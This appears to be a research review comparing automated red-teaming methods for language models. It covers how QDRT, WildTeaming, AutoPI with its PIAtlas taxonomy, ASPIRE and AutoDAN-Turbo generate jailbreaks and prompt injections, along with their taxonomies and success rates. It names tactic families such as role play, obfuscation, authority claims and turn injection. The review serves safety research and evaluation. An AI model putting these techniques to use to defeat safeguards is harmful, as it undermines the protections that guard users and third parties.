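| Ruby Teaming | 45.5, 58% | 74.8, 82% | 64.6, 54% |
| GFlowNets | 80.2, 74% | 77.0, 75% | 101.3, 80% |
| QDRT | 102.2, 96% | 93.9, 98% | 130.2, 98% |

Wang and colleagues report that QDRT improves the QD-Score by 25.97% and coverage by 27.63%. These figures match its average relative gains over GFlowNets on the three models. Coverage rose by about 21 percentage points.

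QDRT gets higher QD-Scores because it fills more of the grid; its prompts are no more harmful on average than those from GFlowNets. Dividing each QD-Score by the number of filled cells gives an average score per filled cell of about 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for GFlowNets on Llama, 0.62 and 0.67 on Gemma, and 0.86 and 0.82 on Qwen2.5.

Much of that breadth seems to come from telling the attacker which cell to aim for. Before any reinforcement learning, an attacker fine-tuned on example prompts labelled with their cells reached 75% to 83% coverage, slightly more than the fully trained GFlowNets on every model. The same fine-tuning without labels reached 60% to 73%.

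All the methods had the same grid, targets and judges, and QDRT and GFlowNets also used the same number of evaluations and training steps. The comparison with Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming is less even because those two started from raw benchmark prompts, while the trained attackers learned from prompts that PAIR had already improved. PAIR's versions alone filled about a third of the grid, compared with only about an eighth for the raw prompts.

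QDRT also has the advantage of training on the labels that define the QD-Score, which GFlowNets doesn't use. The team relabelled the prompts with a different model to check that the attackers hadn't merely learned one style judge's quirks, and QDRT's QD-Score was still 25% to 34% higher than that of GFlowNets. The harm scores still came from the classifier that had supplied the reward.

Coverage on this grid is already 96% or more, so breadth can improve only a little. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different list of styles could change the scores, and they leave a systematic test to future work.

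Some researchers have instead changed the grid's contents. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* uses MAP-Elites to sort attacks by strategy and encoding method, and reports that GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash have different weak spots. *RedTWIZ* (2025) keeps a ten-by-ten grid but stores a series of prompts in each cell, for attacks that take several turns of conversation. *PersonaTeaming* has the mutator write from the viewpoint of a persona, such as a red-teaming expert or an ordinary user, and can generate new personas during the search. These changes can lead the search to different prompts, but people still choose most of the categories in advance.

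### Mining tactics from real conversations

WildTeaming, the attack introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale*, replaces the short list with about 5,700 clusters of tactics from real users' conversations. To find them, the researchers took single-message conversations in which OpenAI's moderation system had flagged either the prompt or the reply. They sent each prompt to Tulu 2, a model with light safety training, and kept those that drew a harmful reply. This removed blunt requests that even Tulu 2 refused. Because the researchers started from flagged conversations, the list leaves out attacks too subtle for the moderation system to notice.

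GPT-4 then separated the plain request in each prompt from the tactics around it. For each tactic, it quoted the relevant passage, explained why it matched, and wrote a definition if the tactic was new. The researchers merged duplicates by comparing the definitions' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They compared definitions instead of names because GPT-4 sometimes gave the same tactic very different names.

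The number of clusters depends on how similar two definitions must be before the program merges them. It also depends on the source collections. One yielded 2,526 clusters and the other 3,903, but together they yielded 5,688, so they shared only about 740. The method ecologists use to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping would put the total at 2,526 × 3,903 / 741, or about 13,300 clusters, making the list less than half complete. But if GPT-4 described the same tactic differently from one prompt to the next, the clustering would split one tactic into several, and the overlap would look too small. The estimate therefore gives more reason to doubt the count than to believe that thousands of tactics remain undiscovered.

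To attack a target, the program draws several tactics at random, except that the standard version always includes one particular tactic. It then has an attacker model apply them to a harmful request. Two classifiers reject prompts that are off topic or no longer contain a harmful request, and the attacker model tries again.

In the bookshop example, the program might sample two tactics, humour and a content warning. The attacker model would then write a joking request for the novel's ending, preceded by a spoiler warning. If the new prompt asked only for a joke about detectives, the off-topic classifier would reject it.

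The paper measures whether an attack can break the same request in several different ways. It counts two prompts as different if the similarity of their embeddings is below 0.75. Let A(i) be the share of requests for which the attack finds at least i different successful prompts in 30 attempts. The score is the average over one to five prompts:

[A(1) + A(2) + A(3) + A(4) + A(5)] / 5.

A method that succeeds on every request but finds only one distinct prompt for each would score 20%. AutoDAN, an attack that evolves handwritten templates, scored between 19% and 20% on all four models with reported scores.

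The next table compares WildTeaming with PAIR on 159 HarmBench requests, with the benchmark's own classifier as the judge. Each pair lists WildTeaming's result first. The last column counts the different clusters of tactics in the successful prompts.

| Target | At least one success | Average for one to five | Clusters of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (7B) | 93%, 94% | 88%, 60% | 55, 27 |
| Mistral (7B) | 95%, 96% | 89%, 65% | 52, 30 |
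| Mixtral (8×7B) | 98%, 98% | 87%, 62% | 55, 28 |
| GPT-4 | 80%, 79% | 60%, 45% | 39, 29 |

WildTeaming outperforms the other attack only when the task is to break the same request in several ways. The two attacks look equally good when measured by the usual ASR. Both had 30 attempts per request, so WildTeaming's advantage does not come from having more attempts.

WildTeaming keeps most of its advantage over PAIR without the classifiers that reject poor prompts. On a separate set of requests to Vicuna, it scored 87% with them and 83% without them, while PAIR scored 56%. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the longer list. PAIR revises a prompt in response to the target's replies, so its successive attempts resemble one another. A program that drew from only ten tactics and started afresh each time might also beat PAIR.

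The successful prompts against Vicuna contained 55 clusters of tactics (last column), about twice PAIR's number but only 1% of the size of the full list. The attacker model may have turned many different instructions into similar prompts, or the successes may have come from a small part of the list.

### Learning which tactics to draw

A random draw gives every tactic the same chance, however often it has failed. In Adaptive Instruction Composition, Zymet and colleagues keep WildTeaming's material but train a small neural network to choose from it during the attack. The material consists of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics. Some tactics probably appear in several versions, since there are more than twice as many tactics as clusters. There are over eight trillion ways to combine one request with two tactics, so the network has to generalise from a tiny sample.

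In each trial, the program draws 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic and converts them to embeddings. For each combination k, the network estimates the chance of success, μₖ, and its uncertainty about that estimate, σₖ. The program then draws a score from a normal distribution,

scoreₖ ~ N(μₖ, σₖ²),

and sends the combination with the highest score to the attacker model. When the judge has assessed the target's response, the network updates its estimates. A combination that succeeds is not eligible again, so the network must look for others like it. The method is a form of Thompson sampling.

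The random score prevents the program from always choosing the combination with the highest estimated chance of success. Suppose the network estimates a 40% chance for one combination, with an uncertainty of 5 points, and 20% for another, with an uncertainty of 30 points. The second will get the higher score about 26% of the time. If trials with similar combinations reduce its uncertainty to 10 points and its estimate stays at 20%, it will get the higher score only about 4% of the time. The researchers can scale all the uncertainties up or down. They tested a "subtle" setting that explores widely and an "aggressive" one that concentrates on what has worked.

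Each method had 10,000 trials against each target. The table gives the share of trials that succeeded, as judged by Llama Guard 2.

| Target | Random choice | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7B) | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 9% | 16% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 18% | 25% | 56% |

Learned choice therefore multiplied the success rate by 1.3 to 5.1. The comparison is well matched because the attacker model, the material and the number of trials stayed the same.

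The larger gains come with less variety. Against Llama 3, random choice produced 876 successes across 864 different requests. The aggressive setting produced 4,500 successes across only 1,052 requests, an average of more than four per request. The subtle setting produced fewer successes, 1,552, but they covered 1,321 requests, and its prompts were about as varied as those from random choice. A team that wants broad training data might well prefer the subtle setting despite its lower ASR.

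The aggressive setting narrowed the range of requests much more than the range of tactics. Against Mistral, every 500 successes still involved about 480 different tactics. Zymet and colleagues infer that the targets have defences against certain kinds of request but not certain kinds of tactic. If so, much of the gain came from learning which requests the target would answer. Rainbow Teaming's mutator could also switch to easier requests, and its ASR was far lower when the requests were fixed by a benchmark.

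What the network learned also carried over to other models. After training on Mistral, the aggressive version succeeded in 25% of trials against Llama 3 without further training, compared with 9% for random choice. This fits the idea that the network had learned which requests are easy, since many models probably refuse the same ones, but it could also have learned tactics that work on many models.

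A test on HarmBench used fixed requests, so the network could choose only the tactics. After 10,000 training trials on other requests, it had up to 150 attempts at each of 400 requests. It succeeded on 100% of them against Mistral and 93.4% against Llama 3. AutoDAN-Turbo, the best of the other methods, reached 97.6% and 67.2%, according to figures copied from its own paper.

Zymet and colleagues did not include random choice in this test, although it would have been the most informative comparison. Random choice might also have succeeded on many requests with 150 attempts at each, so the published results don't show how much of the 93.4% is due to learning.

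### Does a longer list find what a shorter one misses?

When two methods use the same list of tactics, as Ruby Teaming and Rainbow Teaming do, and their budgets and judges also match, a higher ASR means a more efficient search. It is not evidence about tactics outside the list. Adaptive Instruction Composition's gain over random choice is also a gain in efficiency, since both methods draw from the same 13,311 tactics.

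A longer list of tactics can reveal omissions, but only if its entries are new in substance. Zymet and colleagues grouped the 1,414 tactics that had worked against Llama 3 in the subtle setting and found nine families, including role play, fictional framing and obfuscation. Rainbow Teaming has ten attack styles, and some are plainly the same as these families. The number of families depends on the clustering method, but finding so few suggests that most of the extra entries are variations on a few familiar ideas.

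The tactics that *WildTeaming at Scale* presents as previously undocumented are similarly mixed. Blaming the model for not complying arguably belongs under Rainbow Teaming's "emotional manipulation" style, which includes appeals to guilt. But none of the ten styles clearly covers putting a content warning before the harmful material. That omission alone doesn't show that the tactic works on requests where the listed styles fail.

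Combining tactics doesn't seem to add much by itself either. When Zymet and colleagues gave the attacker model three random tactics instead of one, successes in 10,000 trials fell from 2,521 to 2,503 on Mistral and from 1,830 to 1,771 on Llama 3.3. This is evidence that having more combinations to choose from doesn't automatically lead to better attacks, at least when a program picks them at random.

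A long list of tactics appears to help most in the HarmBench results that Zymet and colleagues compiled for Llama 3. Adaptive Instruction Composition scored 93.4%, compared with 24.4% for Rainbow Teaming and 16.1% for a version of Zeng and colleagues' attack that used five persuasion techniques. But these methods also differed in their attacker models, training and number of attempts, so list length may explain little of the gap.

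A cleaner experiment would vary only the length of the list, keeping the program, requests, attacker model, judge and number of attempts the same. It would count the requests that succeed with the long list but never with the short one, even after many attempts. None of these studies did that. The closest evidence is that handwritten templates worked on Claude 2 when Zeng and colleagues' persuasive prompts did not, but those templates came from a different list, not a longer one.

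## In what ways could a fixed taxonomy limit what is found?

A fixed list of tactics could restrict an attacker to prompts that fit its categories. The attacker could also miss combinations of tactics by using them only one at a time. The list could limit measurement too, because a coverage figure counts only the listed categories. The first limit is the weakest, at least when a language model writes the prompts.

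### Prompts that fit no category

A technique label influences what a language model writes but doesn't fully determine it. An attacker model asked for a prompt that uses flattery may produce flattery, some other tactic or a mixture. In Zeng and colleagues' sample, about 7% of the prompts missed the intended technique, and some asked the target to play a character, which isn't one of the 40 persuasion techniques.

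Whether a prompt with an unlisted tactic survives depends on how the program selects prompts. The persuasion attack accepts any prompt that gets the top score from the judge. Rainbow Teaming never checks its cell labels, so such a prompt can take a cell and become a parent. Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming penalises prompts that don't match their labels, so a harmful prompt whose tactic has no label would probably get a low reward, and training would steer the attacker away from it. Checking the labels makes an archive more trustworthy, but it also restricts the search more to the listed tactics.

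A program that follows a fixed taxonomy may produce unlisted tactics by accident, but this is a poor way to find them. If one prompt in 1,000 used an unlisted tactic, the persuasion scan of 33,600 prompts would contain about 34 such prompts. Each would be counted under the technique specified in the program's request, so nobody would notice the new tactic without reading the prompts, and nothing would lead the program to generate more like it.

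### Combinations of listed tactics

If each prompt uses one technique, a list of 40 gives 40 options. The number of ways to choose k tactics from n is

n! / (k! (n − k)!),

which gives 780 pairs and 9,880 triples for the 40 persuasion techniques. Rainbow Teaming's ten attack styles give 45 pairs and 120 triples. Neither program sets out to try any of these combinations, although some of its prompts will mix tactics by chance.

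The persuasion scan used 840 prompts per technique (20 versions of each of 42 requests). At that rate, testing every pair of techniques would take 655,200 prompts, and testing every triple would take about 8.3 million.

The counts overstate how much an attacker misses by trying one technique at a time, because many combinations add little. A prompt that uses both "logical appeal" and "evidence-based persuasion" would hardly differ from one that uses only one of them. A pair is a discovery only if it works on requests where each tactic fails on its own.

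Zymet and colleagues found that giving the attacker model three random tactics instead of one did not produce more successes. That result is an average, which can hide a few very strong combinations. Suppose that 775 of the 780 pairs succeed 20% of the time, like the single techniques, and the other five always succeed. The average over all pairs is then 20.5%, which researchers could easily mistake for no improvement. A program that learns which combinations work, as Adaptive Instruction Composition does, is more likely than a random draw to find those five. The search program and its budget therefore limit which combinations are found more than the list does.

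### Full coverage of an incomplete list

A grid can be full while every tactic outside it goes untested, and nothing in the coverage figure shows the gap.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, express the consequence as an inequality. Let C be the set of all classes of attack technique and S the classes that a test includes. Let R_c be the target's survival rate against class c, meaning the share of scenarios in which it withstands a best-effort attacker who may use only that class. Then

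the lowest R_c over the classes in S ≥ the lowest R_c over the classes in C.

The inequality holds because the minimum of part of a set can't be below the minimum of the whole set. The two sides are equal only if the test includes a class against which the target is weakest. Otherwise, the test overstates the target's worst-case robustness.

One attack class missing from a taxonomy can matter more than several that it includes. Suppose a chatbot's survival rates are 80% against role play, 70% against emotional appeals and 35% against fake formatting. A test that covers only role play and emotional appeals would give a worst case of 70%, twice the true figure. If the test also covered misspellings, a fourth class with a survival rate of 90%, it would include three of the four classes, but its worst case would still be 70%.

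Even the true minimum survival rate can overstate robustness, because a real attacker can switch between classes. Out of 100 scenarios, the first three classes in this example break 20, 30 and 65. If fake formatting, which breaks 65, also breaks every scenario that the other two break, 35 scenarios survive all three. But if role play and emotional appeals together break those 35, none survives. The overall survival rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 35%, depending on how much the successes overlap.

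The definition of R_c also assumes a best-effort attacker. If the attacker tries a class only briefly, the measured survival rate will be too high even though the class is on the list. A low survival rate is strong evidence of weakness, but how much a high rate shows about robustness depends on which classes are on the list and how hard the attacker tried each one.

Damianakis and Psounis use the inequality as an illustration. In their experiments, they instead report the fraction of taxonomy entries with at least one successful attack. Either a robust target or an attacker with little variety can lower this fraction, so it is most useful for comparing attackers on the same target.

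### Prompt injection and the PIAtlas taxonomy

Those experiments concern prompt injection, a different problem from jailbreaking. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise a page of recipes, and someone has planted a sentence in the page telling the assistant to end with a limerick. If the assistant obeys, the injection has worked, even though the limerick is harmless and no safety training forbids it. The assistant's mistake is to treat text from a web page as an instruction.

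A jailbreak attacks a model's safety training, whereas prompt injection overrides other instructions the model was given. The two can overlap, for example when planted text asks for forbidden content. But if a chatbot has no other instructions and a user persuades it to produce forbidden content, that is only a jailbreak, because there was nothing to override. Results on prompt injection show how a list can shape an automated search, but the success rates don't apply to jailbreaks.

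Damianakis and Psounis built their attacker, AutoPI, on PIAtlas, a taxonomy they had published separately in *SoK* (2026). They classify an injection by how its author constructed the text, and leave out how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants and how the attacker found the wording. They start from a simplified account of the decisions a model makes before it acts on an instruction, then assign one class to each part of the text that could affect a decision. The table gives the version that AutoPI uses.

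| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 7 | 26 |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | 5 | 14 |
| Obfuscation | How easy the text is to inspect | 8 | 29 |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 7 | 32 |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | 4 | 13 |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | 3 | 18 |
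| Total | | 34 | 132 |

Damianakis and Psounis compared PIAtlas with earlier schemes and found that two of its classes, structural spoofing and output coercion, were missing from Zeng and colleagues' 40 persuasion techniques. Rainbow Teaming's ten attack styles appear to have the same gaps, since none clearly involves fake formatting or restrictions on the form of the reply. Misspellings, slang and dialects resemble obfuscation, the two kinds of manipulation resemble social engineering, and role play and hypotheticals resemble scenario framing. The lack of output coercion is relevant to jailbreaks too, because some of it, such as telling a model not to refuse, comes from jailbreak research.

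PIAtlas may also have gaps. To look for them, Damianakis and Psounis collected 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes. They matched 779 to at least one of PIAtlas's six classes and judged that the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal. They found no category that required a seventh class.

This is reassuring about known attacks but less so about unknown ones. The researchers did the matching themselves, using classes broad enough to cover many different ideas. Every injection also fits at least one class by definition, because any text that doesn't meet the test for another class counts as instruction manipulation. A new kind of injection would therefore get an existing label, which could hide that it was new. Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes a heuristic and describe their comparison as evidence, not proof.

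The six-class taxonomy's rules for adding a class also favour attacks that are already known. A seventh class must work through a mechanism that the other six don't cover, require a different kind of defence, and recur in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents. These rules keep out curiosities, but a new class can enter only after several people have found it by other means.

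A taxonomy can also miss attacks by leaving out how an injection reaches the model. Damianakis and Psounis mapped thirteen publicly disclosed incidents to their classes and found that many relied on the delivery to deceive, such as text hidden in a web page's code where a person would not see it. A program could cover every PIAtlas technique without varying the delivery. Similarly, a program could fill every cell of a jailbreak taxonomy built for single messages without including a conversation of several turns.

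In PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label 4,663 injection templates from thirteen benchmarks. The median template combined three techniques from two classes. About 77% used only one or two classes, and none used more than five. Existing attacks thus routinely combine techniques but draw on few classes at a time, so there are fewer useful combinations than the raw counts suggest. Still, a program that tries one taxonomy entry at a time doesn't deliberately build the typical template in this collection.

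### What the AutoPI sweep found

AutoPI attacks agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. Each scenario in its main benchmark, AgentDojo, pairs a user's ordinary task with something the attacker wants the agent to do instead.

AutoPI first tries the seed, a fixed injection that comes with the benchmark. A language model then writes one injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques, using the sub-technique's definition and, usually, an example. If none works, the program rewrites each of these 132 injections up to three times, guided by a judge's diagnosis of what went wrong. It stops at the first success and makes at most 1 + 132 + (3 × 132) = 529 attempts per scenario.

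Damianakis and Psounis compared this sweep with three other attackers on the open model Qwen3.6-35B. PIMiner builds a library of strategies before the attack, and Climbing the Hill trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful injections. AutoDojo uses a language model to optimise injections during the attack. The researchers also tested a version of AutoPI that skips the taxonomy and only rewrites the seed.

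In the next table, the first two numeric columns count how many of the 34 PIAtlas techniques and 132 sub-techniques had at least one success. The last column gives the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeded, with no attacker allowed more computing time than the full sweep.

| Attacker | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 31 | 78 | 42.9% |
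| AutoPI, seed only | 20 | 35 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 48 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 38 | 84.1% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 38 | not comparable |

AutoDojo has no comparable success rate because it skips the hardest part of the benchmark. The sweep succeeded with 91% of the 34 techniques, and no rival exceeded 65%. Together, the rivals succeeded with 28. The sweep added the other six, including encoded text, a change of language and fictional framing, but missed three that had worked for at least one rival. Each technique therefore worked for at least one of the four attackers.

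The three rivals, which other research groups built to maximise success, concentrated on fewer ideas. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority. Scenario framing appeared in 16 of the sweep's successes, which covered all four techniques in that class, but in only one success each for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill and none for AutoDojo. AgentDojo's own templates contain no scenario framing, so a defence could score well on the original benchmark without being tested against it.

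AutoPI's lead is partly circular, because the study measures coverage on the same taxonomy that AutoPI follows when it writes injections. To test how much this matters, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label every attacker's successful injections from the text alone, in three independent passes, without being told which attacker wrote them or which technique was intended. A taxonomy entry counted if at least two passes agreed on it. This avoids the problem of Rainbow Teaming's unchecked cell labels.

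The researchers also compared equal numbers of successes, since more successes give more chances to show a new technique. With 98 successes each, the sweep covered an average of 22.9 techniques and PIMiner 20.4, a much smaller lead than 31 to 22. Another check ignored the taxonomy and used two embedding models to measure how much the injections differed in meaning. Over all scenarios, PIMiner tied with the sweep on one model and beat it on the other. The seed alone could break some scenarios, and these all contribute the same text to AutoPI's results. After the researchers removed those scenarios, the sweep led on both models.

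AutoPI's successes therefore do seem more varied, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the measure. Blind labelling also can't remove the most important part of the circularity here, because all the labels come from PIAtlas. A rival method that discovered a technique outside PIAtlas's 34 would have received no credit for finding a new one.

The sweep's measured coverage may be too low because the program stops at the first success in each scenario and starts with the techniques that the researchers thought most promising. Most obfuscation techniques come late in the order, so many scenarios end before the program reaches them. The 54 sub-techniques without a success therefore include some that failed and some that were rarely tried.

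The full sweep covered more techniques than rewriting the seed but succeeded considerably less often. With 529 attempts per scenario, the sweep broke 42.9% of scenarios, while rewriting the seed broke 67.0% but covered only 20 techniques. Part of the reason is that AgentDojo's seed was already strong. On a second benchmark, where the same seed broke none of the 41 scenarios, the sweep broke 14 and rewriting the seed broke 12. A difference of two scenarios is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a list is most useful when the attacker has no good starting point.

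Attacks on a more robust model, Claude Haiku 5.5, succeeded too rarely to support firm conclusions. The sweep broke 6 of 97 scenarios, compared with 5 each for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill and 4 for the seed alone. The paper reports the sweep's advantage over the others as 20% to 50%, a difference of one or two scenarios. The sweep's six successes covered nine techniques, and Climbing the Hill's five covered seven.

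AutoPI tries only one sub-technique per injection, so it doesn't deliberately test combinations. The 132 entries in its taxonomy could form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 triples. Damianakis and Psounis leave deliberate combinations and runs with other taxonomies to future work. They also didn't train a model on the attacks, so the experiments don't show whether the extra variety would improve a defence.

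### How categories can widen a search

A fixed taxonomy can leave out tactics, but an attacker searching without one may miss more. A program that only makes small changes to what has already worked tends to stay near its starting point. If it has to work through a set of categories, it must try other tactics even when the current one is succeeding.

A general attacker can miss weaknesses that an attacker limited to one technique finds. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test from Google's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in which a general adaptive attacker broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of tool-use scenarios at 150 attempts. An attacker limited to turn injection, a form of structural spoofing, broke it in 64% of the same scenarios, so at least 24% of the scenarios fell only to the restricted attacker.

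An attacker that may use any technique can also use turn injection, so with unlimited attempts it should do at least as well as an attacker limited to turn injection. Within its actual budget, it evidently either didn't find this effective technique or spent too little effort on it. The survival rate of 60% therefore overstated the model's robustness.

Turn injection was a good choice for this model, so the test doesn't show that restricting an attacker to just any technique helps. An attacker restricted to a poor technique would presumably have done worse than the general one. A team that didn't know the best technique in advance would have to run a separate search for each category and spend compute on the ones that fail. The list makes this possible by supplying the categories, but it can direct effort only towards techniques that someone has already named.

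To explain why general searches miss techniques, Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that successful injections form separate regions of the search space, roughly one for each way of constructing the text. Small changes of wording move a search within a region but seldom to another. If so, a taxonomy would provide a starting point near each known region, but unknown regions would remain hard to reach from those points by small edits.

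Damianakis and Psounis's evidence for the regions is mixed. They converted the 4,663 labelled templates into embeddings and used a program to group them without the labels. They then scored how well the groups matched the taxonomy, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.51 when they instructed the embedding model to represent how a prompt is built, and 0.36 without that instruction.

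Within a benchmark, two templates with the same set of techniques shared a group 98% of the time, compared with 39% for templates with different sets. But across benchmarks, templates with identical sets almost never shared a group (0.3% of pairs, against 15% for random pairs). Differences in wording between benchmarks therefore seem to affect the groups at least as much as the techniques do. The templates also included failed attacks, while the conjecture is only about successful ones. The conjecture is still a reasonable motivation for AutoPI's design, but it is not an established fact about how attacks are distributed.

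*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested exploration more directly, again with prompt injections against agents. One component of its search program explores new possibilities, and the other exploits promising ones by repairing partial failures and repeating successes in new settings. The paper counts each distinct combination of harmful consequence, injection method and entry point (such as a calendar entry) as one vulnerability.

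| Version | Distinct vulnerabilities | Tests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring only | 81 | 40.0% |
| Exploiting only | 24 | 45.5% |
| Both | 96 | 52.4% |

Ranking the first two versions by success rate would favour the one that found less than a third as many vulnerabilities as the other. But the design makes a large gap in the number found likely, because the exploiting component working alone can use only the candidates from an initial survey of the agent.

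The count of 96 also says little about the variety of tactics. The same method can produce many vulnerabilities if it works in several places or leads to several consequences. He and colleagues report a diversity index for the methods, calculated as

1 − Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the share of the vulnerabilities that use method i. It gives the chance that two vulnerabilities drawn at random use different methods. The value was about 0.67, which is what three equally common methods would give. Most of the breadth evidently came from consequences and entry points, so the result supports deliberate exploration in general more than it supports longer lists of tactics.

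Counting vulnerabilities can still show what the success rate does not. He and colleagues ran the program against three defences. PI-Guard lowered the success rate most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. Yet Damianakis and Psounis note that MELON removed more of the 96 distinct vulnerabilities, 18.8% (about 18) compared with 12.5% (about 12) for PI-Guard. None of the defences reduced the number of injection methods that worked, and a developer who looked only at success rates would miss that every method still had at least one way through.

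He and colleagues' free-form attacker, a general-purpose agent without this structure, succeeded in none of its tests in the main experiment. This seems to favour structured search strongly, but some of the structured program's advantage must come from being able to choose easier combinations. It could choose the user's request and the harmful consequence as well as the injection, while the other attackers had to work with fixed tasks.

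### Old skills in new jailbreaks

If new jailbreaks usually combine old tactics in new ways, a good fixed list already contains most of the tactics needed, and the main limit is how well a program combines them. But if new jailbreaks often introduce tactics unlike any before them, a program that searches only the list will keep missing them, however thorough the search.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question with dictionary learning, a method that describes many examples in terms of a smaller set of shared building blocks. In its usual form, it approximates each example x as

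x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ,

where the d's are the entries in the dictionary and most of the a's are zero, so that each example uses only a few entries. Here the entries are jailbreak skills, and the question is whether later jailbreaks recombine the skills of earlier ones. As Damianakis and Psounis summarise the result, models became more robust to unseen attacks as their training covered more skills, even when the amount of training data stayed the same.

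We would expect this if unseen attacks draw on familiar skills, but it isn't proof. Varied training could also help more generally, by teaching a model to pay attention to what a prompt asks for instead of how it is worded. Such a model would resist some attacks that share no skills with its training data.

A more direct test would be to freeze the dictionary at a certain date and measure how much of each later attack it fails to describe, because anyone who has already seen an attack can write an entry that fits it. The entries also have to be specific. "Changes the context of the request" would describe nearly every jailbreak but give an attacker model little idea of what to write. PIAtlas has the same difficulty, with six classes that seem to cover everything and 132 sub-techniques that are concrete enough to use but less likely to be complete.

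A search can be guided by the part of an attack that a dictionary fails to describe. Damianakis and Psounis mention a defence project, ReTA, that builds on dictionary learning and rewards injections that its existing entries explain poorly. Such a system uses the dictionary to identify familiar attacks so that the search can favour others, rather than to choose the attacker's tactics.

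## Do attackers that devise their own tactics find more?

An attack program that isn't given a list of tactics needs another way to keep the ones that work. PAIR revises its prompts freely but starts from scratch on each new request. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker that names, stores and reuses the tactics that worked, building its own list as it goes.

Each entry is called a strategy, defined as text that, when added to a prompt, raises the score (from 1 to 10) that a judge gives the target's reply. This definition is broader than a set of persuasion techniques or attack styles, because the added text could be an argument, a role, a code or something nobody has named.

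### How AutoDAN-Turbo builds its list

The program starts with an empty library and 50 harmful requests. It builds the library in four steps:

1. The attacker model writes prompts for a request using any method it can think of. The program records each prompt, the target's reply and the judge's score.
2. The program draws two attempts at the same request at random. If one scored higher, another language model, the summariser, compares them and works out what the stronger prompt did differently.
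3. The summariser gives the difference a name and a one-sentence definition. It can see the names and definitions already in the library, and its instructions tell it not to record the same strategy twice.
4. The program stores the new strategy with the stronger prompt as an example. It files the entry under the target's reply to the weaker prompt.

The program files each strategy under the weaker reply, so it can look up what overcame a similar refusal before. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot is asked plainly for a novel's ending and replies that it can't discuss plots, which the judge scores 1. A later prompt asks the chatbot to speak as a retired detective, and the judge gives a 4 to its reply, which hints that the murderer was a relative. The summariser might call the difference "professional persona". When the chatbot next says that it can't discuss plots, about this novel or another,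 the program finds the stored refusal and suggests a persona to the attacker model.

The program's instructions to the attacker model depend on how much the retrieved strategies raised the score in the past. If the best one added more than 5 points, the model must use it. If the gains were between 2 and 5 points, the model may combine several strategies. If none added at least 2 points, the program lists them as methods to avoid and instructs the model to try something new. A fixed taxonomy has no equivalent instruction to look beyond its own list when the listed strategies aren't working.

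After the warm-up, AutoDAN-Turbo made five passes over 400 HarmBench requests, with up to 150 attempts at each request per pass, and kept adding strategies to its library. Liu and colleagues then froze the library and measured the ASR in one more pass over the same requests.

### The comparison with borrowed lists

The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded, according to HarmBench's classifier. The average covers eight models from 2023 and 2024.

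| Attack | Average of eight models | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 57.7% | 88.5% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33.1% | 51.7% |
| TAP | 26.0% | 35.8% |
| PAIR | 22.8% | 31.6% |
| GCG, with strings from other models | 18.6% | 22.4% |
| Persuasion (top five techniques) | 11.1% | 8.4% |

The abstract describes AutoDAN-Turbo's attack success rate as 74.3% higher than its rivals'. This is a relative gain over Rainbow Teaming, and the absolute difference is 24.6 percentage points. The lead is still large, and it was measured with a classifier other than the judge that guided the search, so it is less likely that the attack merely exploited one judge's mistakes.

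The comparison puts the two attacks that use borrowed lists at a disadvantage. The persuasion attack used only five of its 40 techniques, and Rainbow Teaming had to work on fixed requests, which its inventors say it is less suited to. AutoDAN-Turbo had also built its library on the 400 requests used for the final test. This advantage was probably small, because the attack success rate fell by less than 4% when its finished libraries were tried on requests from other datasets.

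Liu and colleagues state that the rival methods ran for the same total number of iterations. They also report results at equal numbers of target queries for GCG, PAIR and TAP, but not for the two attacks with borrowed lists. The next table shows those results averaged over seven target models, with the small model Gemma 7B as AutoDAN-Turbo's attacker.

| Queries per request | AutoDAN-Turbo | TAP | PAIR | GCG |
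|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.2% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 25 | 36.1% | 22.6% | 21.4% | 19.9% |
| 125 | 52.5% | 22.6% | 21.4% | 19.9% |

With ten queries, the four attacks perform almost equally well. AutoDAN-Turbo pulls ahead later, as expected of a method that has to fill its library first. Oddly, the other three gain nothing from a hundred more queries. Liu and colleagues set their models to a temperature of zero, which removes randomness from the output. An attacker model with that setting would write the same prompts whenever it restarted from the same point, so the plateau may be due to the set-up as much as to the rival methods.

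It is also unclear whether the attacker models were equally capable, since the description of the rival methods doesn't name theirs. A difference in capability could matter a great deal. In another experiment, the team gave the same library of 21 strategies to several attacker models. Against Llama 3 8B, the ASR was 39.2% when Llama 2 7B wrote the prompts and 57.0%, almost 18 points higher, when Llama 3 70B wrote them.

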